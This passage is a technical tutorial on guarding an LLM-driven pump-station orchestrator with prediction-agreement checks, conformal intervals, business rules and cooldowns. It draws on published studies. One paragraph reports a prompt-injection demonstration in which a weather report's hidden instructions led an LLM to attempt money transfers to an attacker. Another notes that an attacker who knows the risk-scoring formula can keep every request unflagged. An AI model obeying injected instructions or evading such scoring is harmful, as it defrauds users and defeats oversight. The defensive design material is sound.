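When the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the check raises half as many alarms as it would if the errors were independent, and it accepts five and a half times as many wrong answers. An operator who sees only the alarms might conclude that the models had improved. To tell improved models from correlated errors, the operator needs known outcomes for at least a sample of the accepted cases.

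Overall accuracy can mislead in the same way when failures are rare. If the pump fails after 1 percent of cases, two models that always answer "no" agree on every case and are each 99 percent accurate, but they miss every failure.

### Shared errors in separately written programs

The classic experiment on this question used ordinary programs. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system compares the outputs or takes a majority vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more.

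Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* defends it.

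The count includes tests on which two programs failed in different ways. Each program returned 241 values per test, so comparing the outputs would have exposed some of the joint failures. When two models both get a yes-or-no prediction wrong, they give the same answer, so comparing them cannot reveal the error.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. Forty-eight programs passed the entry tests, and two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against an expected 115. Many made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle through three points when the task asked for the smallest circle containing them. Majority votes among three programs still reduced the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more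 than half of all the failures.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain from voting in a broader test, with 12 LLMs and 224 programming problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups from a single LLM achieved less than 30 percent. Using different models therefore helps, but it does not make their errors independent.

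### Shared errors between language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two LLMs choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 LLMs answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs that were both wrong chose the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. Among 349 LLMs answering 12,032 questions, mostly with more options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices. In a third dataset, 20 LLMs rated 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

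These percentages do not show how often two models are wrong at once, which is what the two-model calculation needs. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured that correlation directly for LLMs that judge which of two responses is better. It averaged 0.21 among ten judges built from smaller open-weight models. Their effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1+9\times 0.21} \approx 3.5,$$

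so ten judges carried about as much information on the average error rate as 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had an average accuracy of 92 percent and an error correlation of 0.56. With $p = 0.08$ and $\rho = 0.56$, two such judges would disagree on 6.5 percent of cases and be wrong on 5.1 percent of the rest. That is better than the 8 percent error of one judge alone, but far from the 0.8 percent that independence would give. The correlation of 0.5 in the worked example is therefore realistic for strong LLMs, though these judges compared texts and did not predict machine failures.

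*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) studies a task closer to forecasting. Three LLMs estimated the probability of the event in each of 568 questions from a forecasting website, and their errors correlated at 0.77. This figure probably overstates the dependence between the models, because each error is the estimate minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the outcome is the same for every model. Even two models that returned unrelated estimates near 0.5 would have strongly correlated errors by this measure. The models, which include GPT-4o, are also a few generations old.

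### Repeated runs of one model

Running the orchestrator several times shows whether its choice is stable. If it orders an inspection in three runs and shuts the pump down in two, the decision depends partly on chance and needs review. Stability is weaker evidence that the choice is correct, because every run uses the same model and data, so the same error could recur in every run.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, split the error of repeated numerical estimates into parts. The mean squared error of an average of $N$ runs is

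$$\mu^2 + A + \frac{B}{N},$$

where $\mu$ is the model's overall bias, $A$ the variance of the error that all runs share on a question, and $B$ the variance between runs on the same question. More runs reduce only the last term. Fifteen open-weight models answered 529 questions that required rough estimates, and in the median model $A$ made up 91 percent of $A + B$. Averaging thirty runs therefore reduced the typical error by only 1.7 percent. When the runs saw each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds, their spread fell by 93 percent while the shared error stayed the same. Agreement reached through discussion is thus no evidence of accuracy, and two models in an agreement check should answer without seeing each other's predictions.

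Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. Agreement among 50 runs correlated weakly with correctness. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of runs on most of the science questions, and 48 percent of those consistent answers were wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agents that behaved consistently were more often correct overall. On hard tasks, though, an automatic score marked 52 of 61 consistent results as wrong. That share is high partly because "hard" tasks were defined as those the models mostly failed, but these are also the tasks on which an operator most needs a warning.

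### Ensembles of predictive models

Agreement between forecasting models trained on sensor data can also make them look more accurate than they are. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, trained ten neural networks to predict river flow in 269 catchments in Western Canada. The networks differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data. On ordinary days, the errors were about twice as large as the spread between the networks implied. They were 4.3 times as large in the top tenth of predicted flows, and 18 times as large on days when the river exceeded its highest level in the training data. Part of that last figure arises because those days were selected by measured flow, which is less certain at extremes.

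The spread did rank the predictions well, since a larger spread tended to come with a larger error. Ranking by predicted flow alone worked almost as well, though, so the ensemble added little to the ranking. Ranking is enough for choosing which ten predictions a person should review today, but a fixed tolerance also needs the spread to have the right scale. A tolerance set on ordinary days would accept errors that are much too large during a flood. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports the same pattern for an ensemble that models a robot's movements, where the members' errors were 8.3 times as large as their disagreement.

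Disagreement between models can still reveal changes that a single model's confidence does not. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), three networks outlined brain tumours in deliberately degraded scans. Their disagreement rose by about 23 percent under uneven brightness and 31 percent under blur, while the confidence of a single network barely changed. However, *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) points out that ensemble disagreement cannot detect a change that leaves the inputs as they were. If the station switches to a lubricant with which bearings fail at lower vibration, the readings will look the same as before and the models will agree on an outdated answer.

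### Predictions with a stated error rate

*Conformal prediction* puts an interval around a prediction and guarantees how often the interval contains the true value. Suppose a model forecasts the bearing temperature one hour ahead. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Take $n$ held-out cases and compute the absolute error of each forecast.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, such as 0.10.
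3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Call it $q$.
4. Report each new forecast $\hat{y}$ as the interval from $\hat{y} - q$ to $\hat{y} + q$.

With 99 held-out cases, $q$ is the 90th smallest error. If $q$ is 4 °C, a forecast of 70 °C becomes an interval from 66 to 74 °C, and at least 90 percent of such intervals will contain the true temperature. This coverage holds even for a poor model, but its intervals will be wide. The system can abstain when the interval includes a temperature at which it would act differently.

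The guaranteed 90 percent coverage is an average over all cases. If 1 percent of cases precede a failure, the intervals could miss the true value in all of them and still meet the guarantee.

*Selective prediction* lets a model answer only when a risk score $r(x)$ for the input $x$ is at most a threshold $\tau$. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) defines the *selective risk* as the error rate among the answered cases,

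$$R(\tau) = \Pr[\hat{y}(x) \neq y \mid r(x) \le \tau],$$

where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the model's answer and $y$ the correct one. An agreement check fits this definition if the difference between two models serves as the risk score. The upper limits in the tolerance table are then a simple guarantee on selective risk. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a related method, conformal risk control, which limits the average of any bounded loss and so lets an operator count some errors as more costly than others.

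These guarantees assume that future cases resemble the held-out ones. Conformal prediction needs *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the cases, old and new, would not change their joint probability. Readings from a bearing that is wearing out violate this because later ones differ systematically from earlier ones. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) notes that after a sudden, unforeseen change, the interval can miss the true value with probability close to one.

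Slow drift weakens the guarantee gradually. For a conformal method that works while a model trains on a sequence of data, *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) proves that the prediction set contains the true value with probability of at least

$$1 - 2\alpha - 2\bar{d},$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between the distributions of past cases and that of the new one. (The distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to the same event.) With $\alpha = 0.05$, the guarantee is 90 percent without drift and only 70 percent at an average distance of 0.1. Actual performance may be better, since this is a lower limit.

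### Keeping the guarantee under drift

One remedy is to compute $q$ from recent errors only. Another, adaptive conformal inference, changes the working miss rate after every case. *OmniST* (2026), a forecasting system for sensor networks, combines the two. The update rule is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 if it did not, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009 and widens the next interval, while a hit raises it by 0.001. In the long run the share of misses approaches $\alpha$ for any sequence of data. In the OmniST experiments the combination kept closest to the target, at the cost of wider intervals.

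The rule works over the long run, which may be too late for a pump that fails once. It also needs the true outcome after each prediction. For temperatures, that outcome arrives an hour later, but when a predicted failure leads to a shutdown, nobody finds out whether the pump would have failed.

Selective prediction also becomes less reliable when the inputs change. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a certified system on user requests, some of them outside its scope. When 30 percent of requests were out of scope, only 75 percent of the accepted answers were correct. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix restored this to 93.5 percent, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. According to *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026), reweighting inputs assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. When that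 relation did change in the *Available Guardrails* experiments, the system needed new labels, and at a shift of 10 percent it stopped answering altogether. Monitoring detected a 2.5 percent shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3 percent of the time.

No method removes this limit entirely. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) uses earlier hardness results to argue that a guarantee under arbitrary change requires either assumptions about the change or permission to abstain. At the pump station, that means recalibrating on recent data and treating the old guarantee as void after any change to a sensor, lubricant or bearing.

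### What to do when predictions disagree

A system that abstains when its predictions disagree still needs a default action, because a pump without a prediction keeps running. Knight and Leveson mention two early systems with such a default. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a threshold for longer than a set delay. Backup procedures then allowed a safe landing. Swedish State Railways turned signals red whenever two programs gave different results. Both had a safe state to fall back on, which a pump station without a working standby pump may lack.

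If a shutdown causes little disruption, the station can follow the more cautious prediction and act as soon as either model predicts failure. For example, each model might miss 10 percent of failures and raise false alarms in 10 percent of healthy cases. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 1 percent of failures and raises false alarms in 19 percent of healthy cases. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 5.5 percent of failures and raises false alarms in 14.5 percent of healthy cases. Because of the extra false alarms, this rule is better suited to triggering an inspection than a shutdown that interrupts the supply.

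A third model can settle disagreements between the first two. If all three are independent and each is wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong in 2.8 percent of cases. This includes the 1.0 percent of cases in which the first two agree on the wrong answer, so the system never calls the third. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, these undetected errors alone rise to 5.5 percent of cases. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that an LLM choosing between two answers is more likely to adopt a wrong one when it resembles the LLM's own typical errors.

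The majority can also outvote the only correct model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 LLMs was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the votes did not show which. At the pump station, four models in an ensemble may have been trained only on data from healthy bearings, while the fifth, which returned 0.85, was also trained on data from cracked ones. An engineer who knows the training data can give the fifth model more weight. Without that knowledge, the outlier is a reason to inspect the bearing instead of averaging the predictions.

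If a pipeline asks an operator to decide whenever two models disagree, a disagreement rate of 18 percent at one case a minute would produce about 260 questions a day. Grouping consecutive disagreements into one alert, or waiting until a disagreement has lasted several minutes, reduces the load, but any delay must be shorter than the time in which a bearing can seize. The operator also needs to see the readings and both predictions, because a request for approval alone gives no basis for choosing between them.

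*Wrong Together* (2026) tested this kind of referral on LLMs that simulate how people answer survey questions. Sending the comparisons with the most disagreement to human respondents reduced the share of wrong results among the rest. But about half of the remaining comparisons stayed unresolved no matter how many went to people. The station should therefore also have someone check a random sample of the cases on which its models agree.

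## Business rules and cooldowns on actions

The orchestrator can choose a harmful action, such as shutting down the only working pump, even when the readings are correct and the models agree. Business rules and cooldowns apply just before the software executes the command, which is the last chance to prevent such an action.

### How the software tests a tool call

Rules protect the pump only if every command passes through them. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) makes this an explicit assumption of its design. The LLM proposes an action with a justification, and a separate program checks the proposal against the operator's policy and the true state of the system before anything runs. The true state matters because the LLM may be wrong about it. For example, an LLM might issue a valid command to terminate a server without knowing that the server holds a critical database. In a prototype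 for cloud infrastructure, the checks added a median of 12.4 milliseconds, which is negligible for a pump.

At the pump station, the software could handle each command like this:

1. Look up the command in a list of allowed actions and reject it if it is missing.
2. Test the arguments. The pump must exist, and a requested speed must lie between 40 and 100 percent.
3. Test the preconditions on the current state, such as a working standby pump.
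4. Test whether any steps that must come first have finished.
5. Ask a person for approval if the action is costly or hard to undo.
6. Check the cooldown and record the action.
7. Execute the command and confirm the result from the sensors.

A list of allowed actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because if an engineer forgets an entry, the system blocks a legitimate action, which someone will notice, rather than letting through one that should be blocked.

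**Argument limits.** A limit on one command does not limit the total change. If each command may lower the speed by at most 10 percentage points, five commands in a row still take the pump from 100 to 50 percent. A limit on the *ramp rate*, or the speed of change, also needs a minimum time between commands. With a step of at most $\Delta$ and a minimum interval $c$, the total change in a period $T$ is at most

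$$\Delta\left(\left\lfloor \frac{T}{c} \right\rfloor + 1\right),$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Steps of 10 points at least 5 minutes apart allow a change of up to 30 points in 10 minutes.

An LLM may break a limit even when its instructions state it. In *When LLM Meets Time Series*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight LLMs to forecast electricity load within a limit, such as a maximum load or ramp rate. The LLMs wrote and ran Python code to produce the forecasts. When they also received weather data, their success rates ranged from 19 to 100 percent for the maximum load and from 13 to 93 percent for the ramp rate. Not every failure was a broken limit, because a forecast also failed if it had the wrong length or an average error of 100 percent or more. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also several generations old. Still, ordinary code can check a limit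 like this in a line or two, so there is little reason to rely on the LLM to follow it.

The limit should also apply to the command, not the forecast. If the LLM lowers its forecast to stay below the maximum load, the operator can no longer tell from the forecast that the load is about to exceed the maximum.

A precondition can become false between the check and the action. For example, one agent may ask to shut down pump 1 while another asks to take the standby pump out of service for maintenance. Each check finds the other pump available, both requests pass, and the station stops delivering water. To prevent this, the software can lock the records of both pumps while it checks and executes one of the requests. The lock only blocks other requests, so the standby pump can still break down after the check.

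**Required order.** In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of LLMs that run networks and cloud services, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) point out that an operator must not only find a correct new configuration but also reach it without breaking a rule on the way. The same applies when the station switches from pump 1 to the standby pump. The station ends up in the same state whichever command comes first, but if pump 1 stops first, the town has no water until the standby pump is up to speed. The rule should therefore require measured flow from the standby pump before pump 1 stops, since a logged start command does not prove that the standby pump is running.

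### A rule as trigger, condition and response

AgentSpec is a language for writing safety rules for LLM agents. As He and Yu describe it, each rule specifies a trigger, a condition and an enforcement mechanism, and the software evaluates it while the agent runs. The rule on the standby pump could take this form:

- **Trigger:** the orchestrator requests a shutdown of pump 1.
- **Condition:** the standby pump's status is not "ready", or the status is more than 60 seconds old.
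- **Response:** block the request, return the reason to the orchestrator and alert the operator.

The trigger keeps the rule from running on unrelated requests. The condition includes a check that the status is recent. The response gives the orchestrator a reason, so it can slow the pump or order an inspection instead of repeating the request.

Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose a second rule requires a shutdown whenever the bearing exceeds 120 °C. If the bearing reaches 125 °C while the standby pump is in the workshop, the first rule forbids the shutdown that the second requires. The operator has to decide in advance whether to risk the pump or the water supply. Otherwise, the outcome depends on which rule the program evaluates first.

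### Which actions need approval

For tools that can change something, Bilal and colleagues distinguish permission to propose a change from permission to carry it out. They describe a ladder of autonomy on which each rung specifies the tools an agent may use and the checks that it cannot bypass. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, and much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or act on their own. The pump station could apply the same idea as follows:

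| Action | Consequence of a mistake | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Read a sensor or query a model | A wasted query | None beyond input checks |
| Order an inspection | A wasted visit | Daily quota |
| Slow the pump | Less water for a while | Speed limits and cooldown |
| Shut the pump down | No water if the standby pump is out | Standby rule, with approval for exceptions |
| Restart after a fault | A wrecked pump | Completed inspection, approval and cooldown |

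An approval should cover one specific action for a short time. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026), a draft standard for controlling what AI agents may do, proposes a token that authorises exactly one action on one resource, works once and soon expires. Without such limits, the orchestrator could restart the pump at 15:00 using an approval given at 10:00, before the bearing started to overheat. The software should also recheck the preconditions after the approval, since the situation may have changed while the operator was deciding.

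### Cooldowns after an action

Each command can satisfy every rule so far and still come too soon after the last one. A cooldown of 30 minutes on restarts works like this:

1. Look up the time of the pump's last restart.
2. Subtract it from the current time.
3. If less than 30 minutes have passed, block the request and return the remaining wait.
4. Otherwise, record the current time as the new last restart and let the request through.

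The software must perform these steps as one *atomic* operation, which means no other request can read or change the record in between. Suppose the last restart was at 10:00, and two agents each request one at 10:31. If both read the record before either updates it, both find that 31 minutes have passed, and the pump gets two start commands. Fernandez requires a database setting under which simultaneous requests have the same effect as if they ran one after another, because a weaker setting can let both requests read the old record.

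If the software records a restart before it happens and the command then fails, the cooldown blocks a second attempt even though the motor never started. To avoid this, the software can first record the restart as pending and cancel the record if the controller confirms that the motor didn't start. If the controller doesn't answer, the record should stay, because the motor may have started.

The record must also survive a restart of the software. If it is kept only in memory, a program that crashes every ten minutes loses it each time, and the pump may start six times an hour. Fernandez offers in-memory storage for development and calls for a durable external store in production. In one test, the external store cut throughput from roughly 376,000 requests per second to 4,200, which is still far more than the one request a minute that the pump station's orchestrator sends. If the record is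 missing, the software should treat the pump as having just restarted and wait the full 30 minutes.

Technicians can also start the pump by hand, without going through the software, so the cooldown should use the pump controller's log of start times, if it has one.

### Which actions share a timer

The effect of a cooldown depends on which requests share the same record.

| One timer for each | Problem |
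|---|---|
| Agent | A second agent can restart the same pump at once |
| Type of command | Restarting pump 1 blocks a restart of pump 2 |
| Type of command on one pump | Different commands can still follow each other quickly |
| Pump | A change of speed blocks an urgent shutdown |
| Station | An action on one pump blocks actions on all the others |

The scope of a cooldown should depend on the damage it is meant to prevent. Frequent starts overheat a pump's motor, so each pump should have its own restart timer, which applies no matter which agent sends the command. If the station's power supply cannot handle two motors starting together, a second timer of perhaps one minute can cover all restarts at the station.

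Fernandez instead tested limits that applied to each agent separately. Up to five agents sent the same payment request for the same account. The protocol approved each agent's first two requests, escalated the third and denied the fourth, so five agents got ten approvals in total. Total approvals grew in proportion to the number of agents, which Fernandez presents as an advantage because agents gain nothing extra by working together. But limits of this kind would not protect a motor that can take only two starts, because five agents could still start it ten times.

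The timer also fails if the same pump has several names. If the orchestrator can write "pump 1", "P1" or "main pump", each name may get its own timer. In another test by Fernandez, ten requests that differed only in the last digits of the account name got past the limit on repeated requests, although all ten still went to a person. The software should convert every name into one fixed identifier before it looks up the record.

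*Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen et al., 2026) shows that when customers share cooldown records, one customer's requests can block another's. A provider should therefore keep each customer's records separate, except for records of real faults in shared equipment.

### What a cooldown guarantees

With a cooldown $c$, the number of actions in a period $T$ is at most

$$N(T) = \left\lfloor \frac{T}{c} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

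The first action can come at the start of the period, and each later one must come at least the cooldown $c$ after the previous one. A cooldown of 30 minutes therefore allows up to 49 restarts in 24 hours, including one at the first moment and one at the last.

Suppose the motor can take only six starts a day. A cooldown alone would have to be longer than four hours to enforce this, and the station would then wait that long for a second restart even on a day that needed only two. A *quota* limits the number of actions in a longer period, so the operator can keep the cooldown at 30 minutes and add a quota of six restarts a day. The cooldown is still needed because the quota alone would allow all six restarts within six minutes.

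The quota should cover any 24-hour period rather than a calendar day. If the count resets at midnight, the pump can restart six times before midnight and six times after, all within five and a half hours even with the 30-minute cooldown. When the quota runs out, the software should refer further requests to a person, because a pump that needs a seventh restart probably has a fault that another restart won't fix.

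A cooldown delays repeat actions even when they are needed. If the pump needs a second restart immediately after the first, it waits the full 30 minutes. If the need is equally likely to arise at any point in the cooldown, the average wait is 15 minutes.

### How long a cooldown should last

A cooldown should last longer than the action takes to show its effect. Suppose a hot bearing takes 20 minutes to cool after the pump slows down, and the orchestrator checks the temperature every 5 minutes. It lowers the speed from 100 to 80 percent. The bearing is still hot 5 minutes later, so the orchestrator lowers the speed again. After 15 minutes it has sent four commands and the pump runs at 20 percent, although the first command might have been enough. A lower limit of 40 percent would have blocked only the last command. With a 25-minute cooldown, the bearing has time to respond to the first reduction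 before the orchestrator can order another.

The cooldown has to cover both the time the bearing takes to cool and any lag in the predictive model's estimate. If the model uses the average temperature of the past hour, its estimate will stay high for a while after the bearing has cooled. If the cooldown ends during that time, the orchestrator will react to heat that is already gone.

A long cooldown is dangerous if it blocks an urgent action. Many designs therefore exempt moves to a safer state. At the pump station, the orchestrator could shut the pump down at any time but would have to wait before restarting it. This exemption causes little extra wear because the pump must restart before it can shut down again, so a limit of 49 restarts also limits shutdowns to 50.

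However, a shutdown is usually the cautious choice only when a standby pump is ready. Otherwise it cuts off the water, and the restart may be urgent. A cooldown on the restart also prolongs any shutdown caused by a bad reading. Code should check the command and the measured state to determine whether an exemption applies. If the orchestrator could get the exemption by calling a request an emergency, one wrong judgment by the LLM would bypass the cooldown.

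### Cooldowns after repeated denials

A second type of cooldown starts when the rules deny several requests in a short time. Repeated denials may mean that the orchestrator is stuck in a loop, has misunderstood its task or is following instructions from an attacker. The pause limits the damage while someone investigates.

In Fernandez's protocol, each request gets a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of points for the type of action, the sensitivity of the resource, the circumstances and the agent's recent behaviour. By default, the protocol approves requests with up to 39 points, refers those with 40 to 69 to a person and denies the rest. A money transfer starts at 35 points, which the protocol approves if the resource is public. A sensitive resource raises the score to 50, so the request goes to a person, and a restricted one raises it to 80, so the protocol denies it. Three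 denials within ten minutes start a 300-second cooldown, during which the protocol blocks all the agent's requests.

Fernandez tested the protocol with 500 identical transfer requests, each worth 35 points. Without a memory of earlier requests, the scoring approved all 500. With that memory, the protocol approved 2, escalated 8, denied 3 and blocked the remaining 487 through the cooldown. Every request had the same timestamp, so the cooldown could not expire. In real time, the agent could have tried again after five minutes. The result also doesn't show that the blocks were correct, because a company paying 500 employees could produce a similar series of requests.

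A small demonstration with a real LLM shows how a legitimate request can trigger the cooldown. A weather report contained hidden instructions to send money to an attacker, and the LLM, DeepSeek-R1 8B, tried twice to comply. The protocol denied both transfers. It then denied a legitimate $50 transfer because it scored the type of action and account but not the amount or the recipient. This third denial locked the agent for five minutes. According to Fernandez, a finer classification of accounts would have referred the legitimate transfer to a person.

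The consequences of denials can last longer than the cooldown. In a simulated attack, three denied requests added 15 points to all the agent's requests for 24 hours. An hour later, the protocol denied an audit command that it had previously referred to a person. Harmless requests still passed. Fernandez considers this appropriate after an attack, but it would be less appropriate if a faulty sensor had caused the denials.

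At the pump station, blocking all requests could be worse than the fault that caused the denials. Suppose the orchestrator requests a shutdown of pump 1 three times while the standby pump is starting up, and the standby rule denies each request. Once the standby pump is ready, the orchestrator still can't shut down pump 1 for another five minutes, even if its bearing is seizing. The cooldown should therefore cover only the denied type of action, or it should exempt moves to a safer state and alert the operator immediately.

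Denials that return a call to the orchestrator for correction shouldn't count towards the limit. If they did, an orchestrator that needed three attempts to write a valid request would lock itself out. In Fernandez's protocol, requests made during a cooldown don't count either, so an agent cannot extend its own cooldown by asking again.

An operator who adopts this kind of cooldown has to set three values:

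- The number of denials. A lower number stops a compromised agent sooner but is more likely to react to a harmless burst.
- The period in which they count. A limit of three in ten minutes never stops an agent that makes two bad requests every ten minutes, or 288 a day.
- The length of the cooldown. Fernandez associates less than 300 seconds with faster recovery from false alarms, and 600 seconds or more with better containment of an attack.

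These values also interact. If three denials come at 10:00, 10:01 and 10:02, a five-minute cooldown ends at 10:07, when all three are still less than ten minutes old. Unless the software clears the count, one more denial starts the next cooldown.

No cooldown starts if an agent makes only requests that pass. Fernandez shows that an attacker who knows the scoring formula can keep every request at zero points. To help detect this, the protocol raises an alert when denials and referrals fall below 10 percent of recent decisions. That threshold would not suit a pump station, where almost every request should be sound. The operator could instead send a few deliberately bad requests in test mode and confirm that the rules still stop them.

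### Pauses between LLM calls

A system can also limit how often it consults the LLM. *Detect First, Explain Later* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) describes such a limit for industrial control systems. Ordinary code checks physical relations, such as whether the level in a tank rises when water flows in, and calculates a score for the worst violation. If the highest score in a recent window reaches a threshold, the system asks an LLM, GPT-5-mini, to explain the problem to the operator. The LLM cannot change the detection result or act on the plant.

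A threshold alone can still cause many LLM calls for one event. If the window covers the current time step and the previous 30, a single high score stays in it for 31 steps, and a system that calls the LLM whenever the threshold is met will call it 31 times. A minimum of 30 steps between calls reduces this to two. The system should make an exception when a different fault appears, or the cooldown from the old fault will delay the operator's explanation of the new one.

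Such a pause saves money and spares the operator repeated messages, but it does not protect equipment, because an orchestrator with permission to act can send several commands after a single call. Each command still needs its own cooldown.

### Hysteresis, damping and quotas

A cooldown limits how fast commands can follow each other but doesn't remove their cause. When the failure estimate fluctuates slightly around a single threshold of 0.50, a 30-minute cooldown only slows the switching to once every half hour. Hysteresis stops it by using separate thresholds, 0.60 for shutdown and 0.40 for restart. But if the estimate swings between 0.35 and 0.65, it crosses both thresholds, and the station still needs the cooldown to limit switching.

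*Damping* reduces the size of each change. For instance, the software might make only half of the remaining change at each step. If the orchestrator requests a drop in pump speed from 100 to 60 percent, the pump goes to 80, then 70, then 65. This gives the temperature time to respond, but it works only for actions that can be done partially, which excludes restarting a pump.

| Mechanism | What it prevents | What it still allows |
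|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | Switching due to small fluctuations | Switching due to large swings |
| Damping | Large sudden changes | Many small changes in one direction |
| Cooldown | Actions in quick succession | Endless repetition at the permitted pace |
| Quota | Too many actions in a long period | A burst that stays within the quota |

ByteDance combines the first three in HeteroScale, which adjusts the number of servers that run its LLMs. Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Chaos*, describe its main algorithm. The program estimates how many servers the current load needs and divides this by the number now running. It adds servers if the ratio $R$ and the time since the last change $t$ satisfy

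$$R > 1 + \theta_{\text{out}} \quad \text{and} \quad t \ge C_{\text{out}},$$

and it removes servers if

$$R < 1 - \theta_{\text{in}} \quad \text{and} \quad t \ge C_{\text{in}}.$$

The two values of $\theta$ provide the hysteresis, and the two values of $C$ are cooldowns. With 100 servers and both thresholds at 0.10, the program changes nothing while the load needs between 90 and 110 servers. If the load grows to need 115, the program adds 15 servers and the ratio returns to 1. The load must then fall by more than 10 percent before the program removes any.

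Both cooldowns start at the most recent change, whether it added or removed servers. If the program removes servers and the load then jumps, it must wait for $C_{\text{out}}$ before it can add any. An operator would normally make $C_{\text{out}}$ short and $C_{\text{in}}$ long, because having too few servers immediately slows the service for users, while having too many only costs money. A shutdown is exempt from the pump's cooldown for the same reason.

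Cooldowns, separate thresholds and small steps don't compensate for a poor signal. Li and colleagues replayed eight hours of production traffic and scaled the servers by different measurements. The number of tokens (pieces of text) produced per second followed the load well. The delay before the first token stayed almost flat under low load and then rose sharply. Scaling by this delay added too many servers and then repeatedly corrected the excess, even though the algorithm for delays has two cooldowns and separate thresholds and changes the number of servers by only 5 to 20 percent at a time. A failure estimate that stays low until shortly before the pump fails could cause similar trouble.

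HeteroScale manages tens of thousands of GPUs at ByteDance and reduced one service's GPU use by 41.3 percent. That figure reflects the whole program, so it does not show how much the cooldowns or hysteresis contributed.

Li and colleagues also describe a way to make a risky action easier to undo. Before HeteroScale shuts down a server, it stops sending the server work but keeps it running and checks whether the service slows down. If the service does slow down, HeteroScale puts the server back into use immediately instead of waiting for a new one to start. When the pump station switches pumps, it could similarly let pump 1 idle until the standby pump has delivered steady flow for several minutes. If the standby pump failed in that time, pump 1 could take over without restarting its motor.

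## What happens when the checks are stacked

A fault gets through a stack of checks only if every layer misses it, but any single layer can block a sound request. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a common picture of this, the Swiss cheese model, in which an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. An extra layer at the pump station often doesn't help, because it can't detect the fault in question, whereas in the model every extra slice helps.

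### Five faults and three layers

| Fault | Input validation | Prediction agreement | Business rules and cooldowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vibration of 4.2 arrives as 4,200 | Range check stops it | Both models return nearly 1 and agree | Allow a shutdown if the standby pump works |
| The temperature sensor drifts upwards by 1 °C a week | Range check passes it, but a comparison with a second sensor can catch it | Catches it only if the models react differently to temperature | Allow actions that follow from it |
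| Models A and B both overestimate the risk | The readings are correct | The models agree | Allow a shutdown if the standby pump works |
| The orchestrator shuts down the only working pump on a correct estimate of 0.30 | The readings are correct | The models agree | Standby rule blocks it |
| The estimate wavers around 0.50 and the pump restarts every two minutes | The readings are correct | The models agree | Cooldown blocks it |

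Only input validation can detect the reading of 4,200, and only the rules on actions can stop the last two faults. Each of these faults gets past the stack exactly as often as it gets past the one layer that can catch it. If the standby pump's status is wrong in 10 percent of the cases in which the orchestrator requests a forbidden shutdown, then 10 percent of those shutdowns go ahead, however good the range check is.

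No layer detects the error that models A and B share. The standby rule still limits the damage, because the town keeps its water after a needless shutdown if a working standby pump takes over.

### When misses multiply

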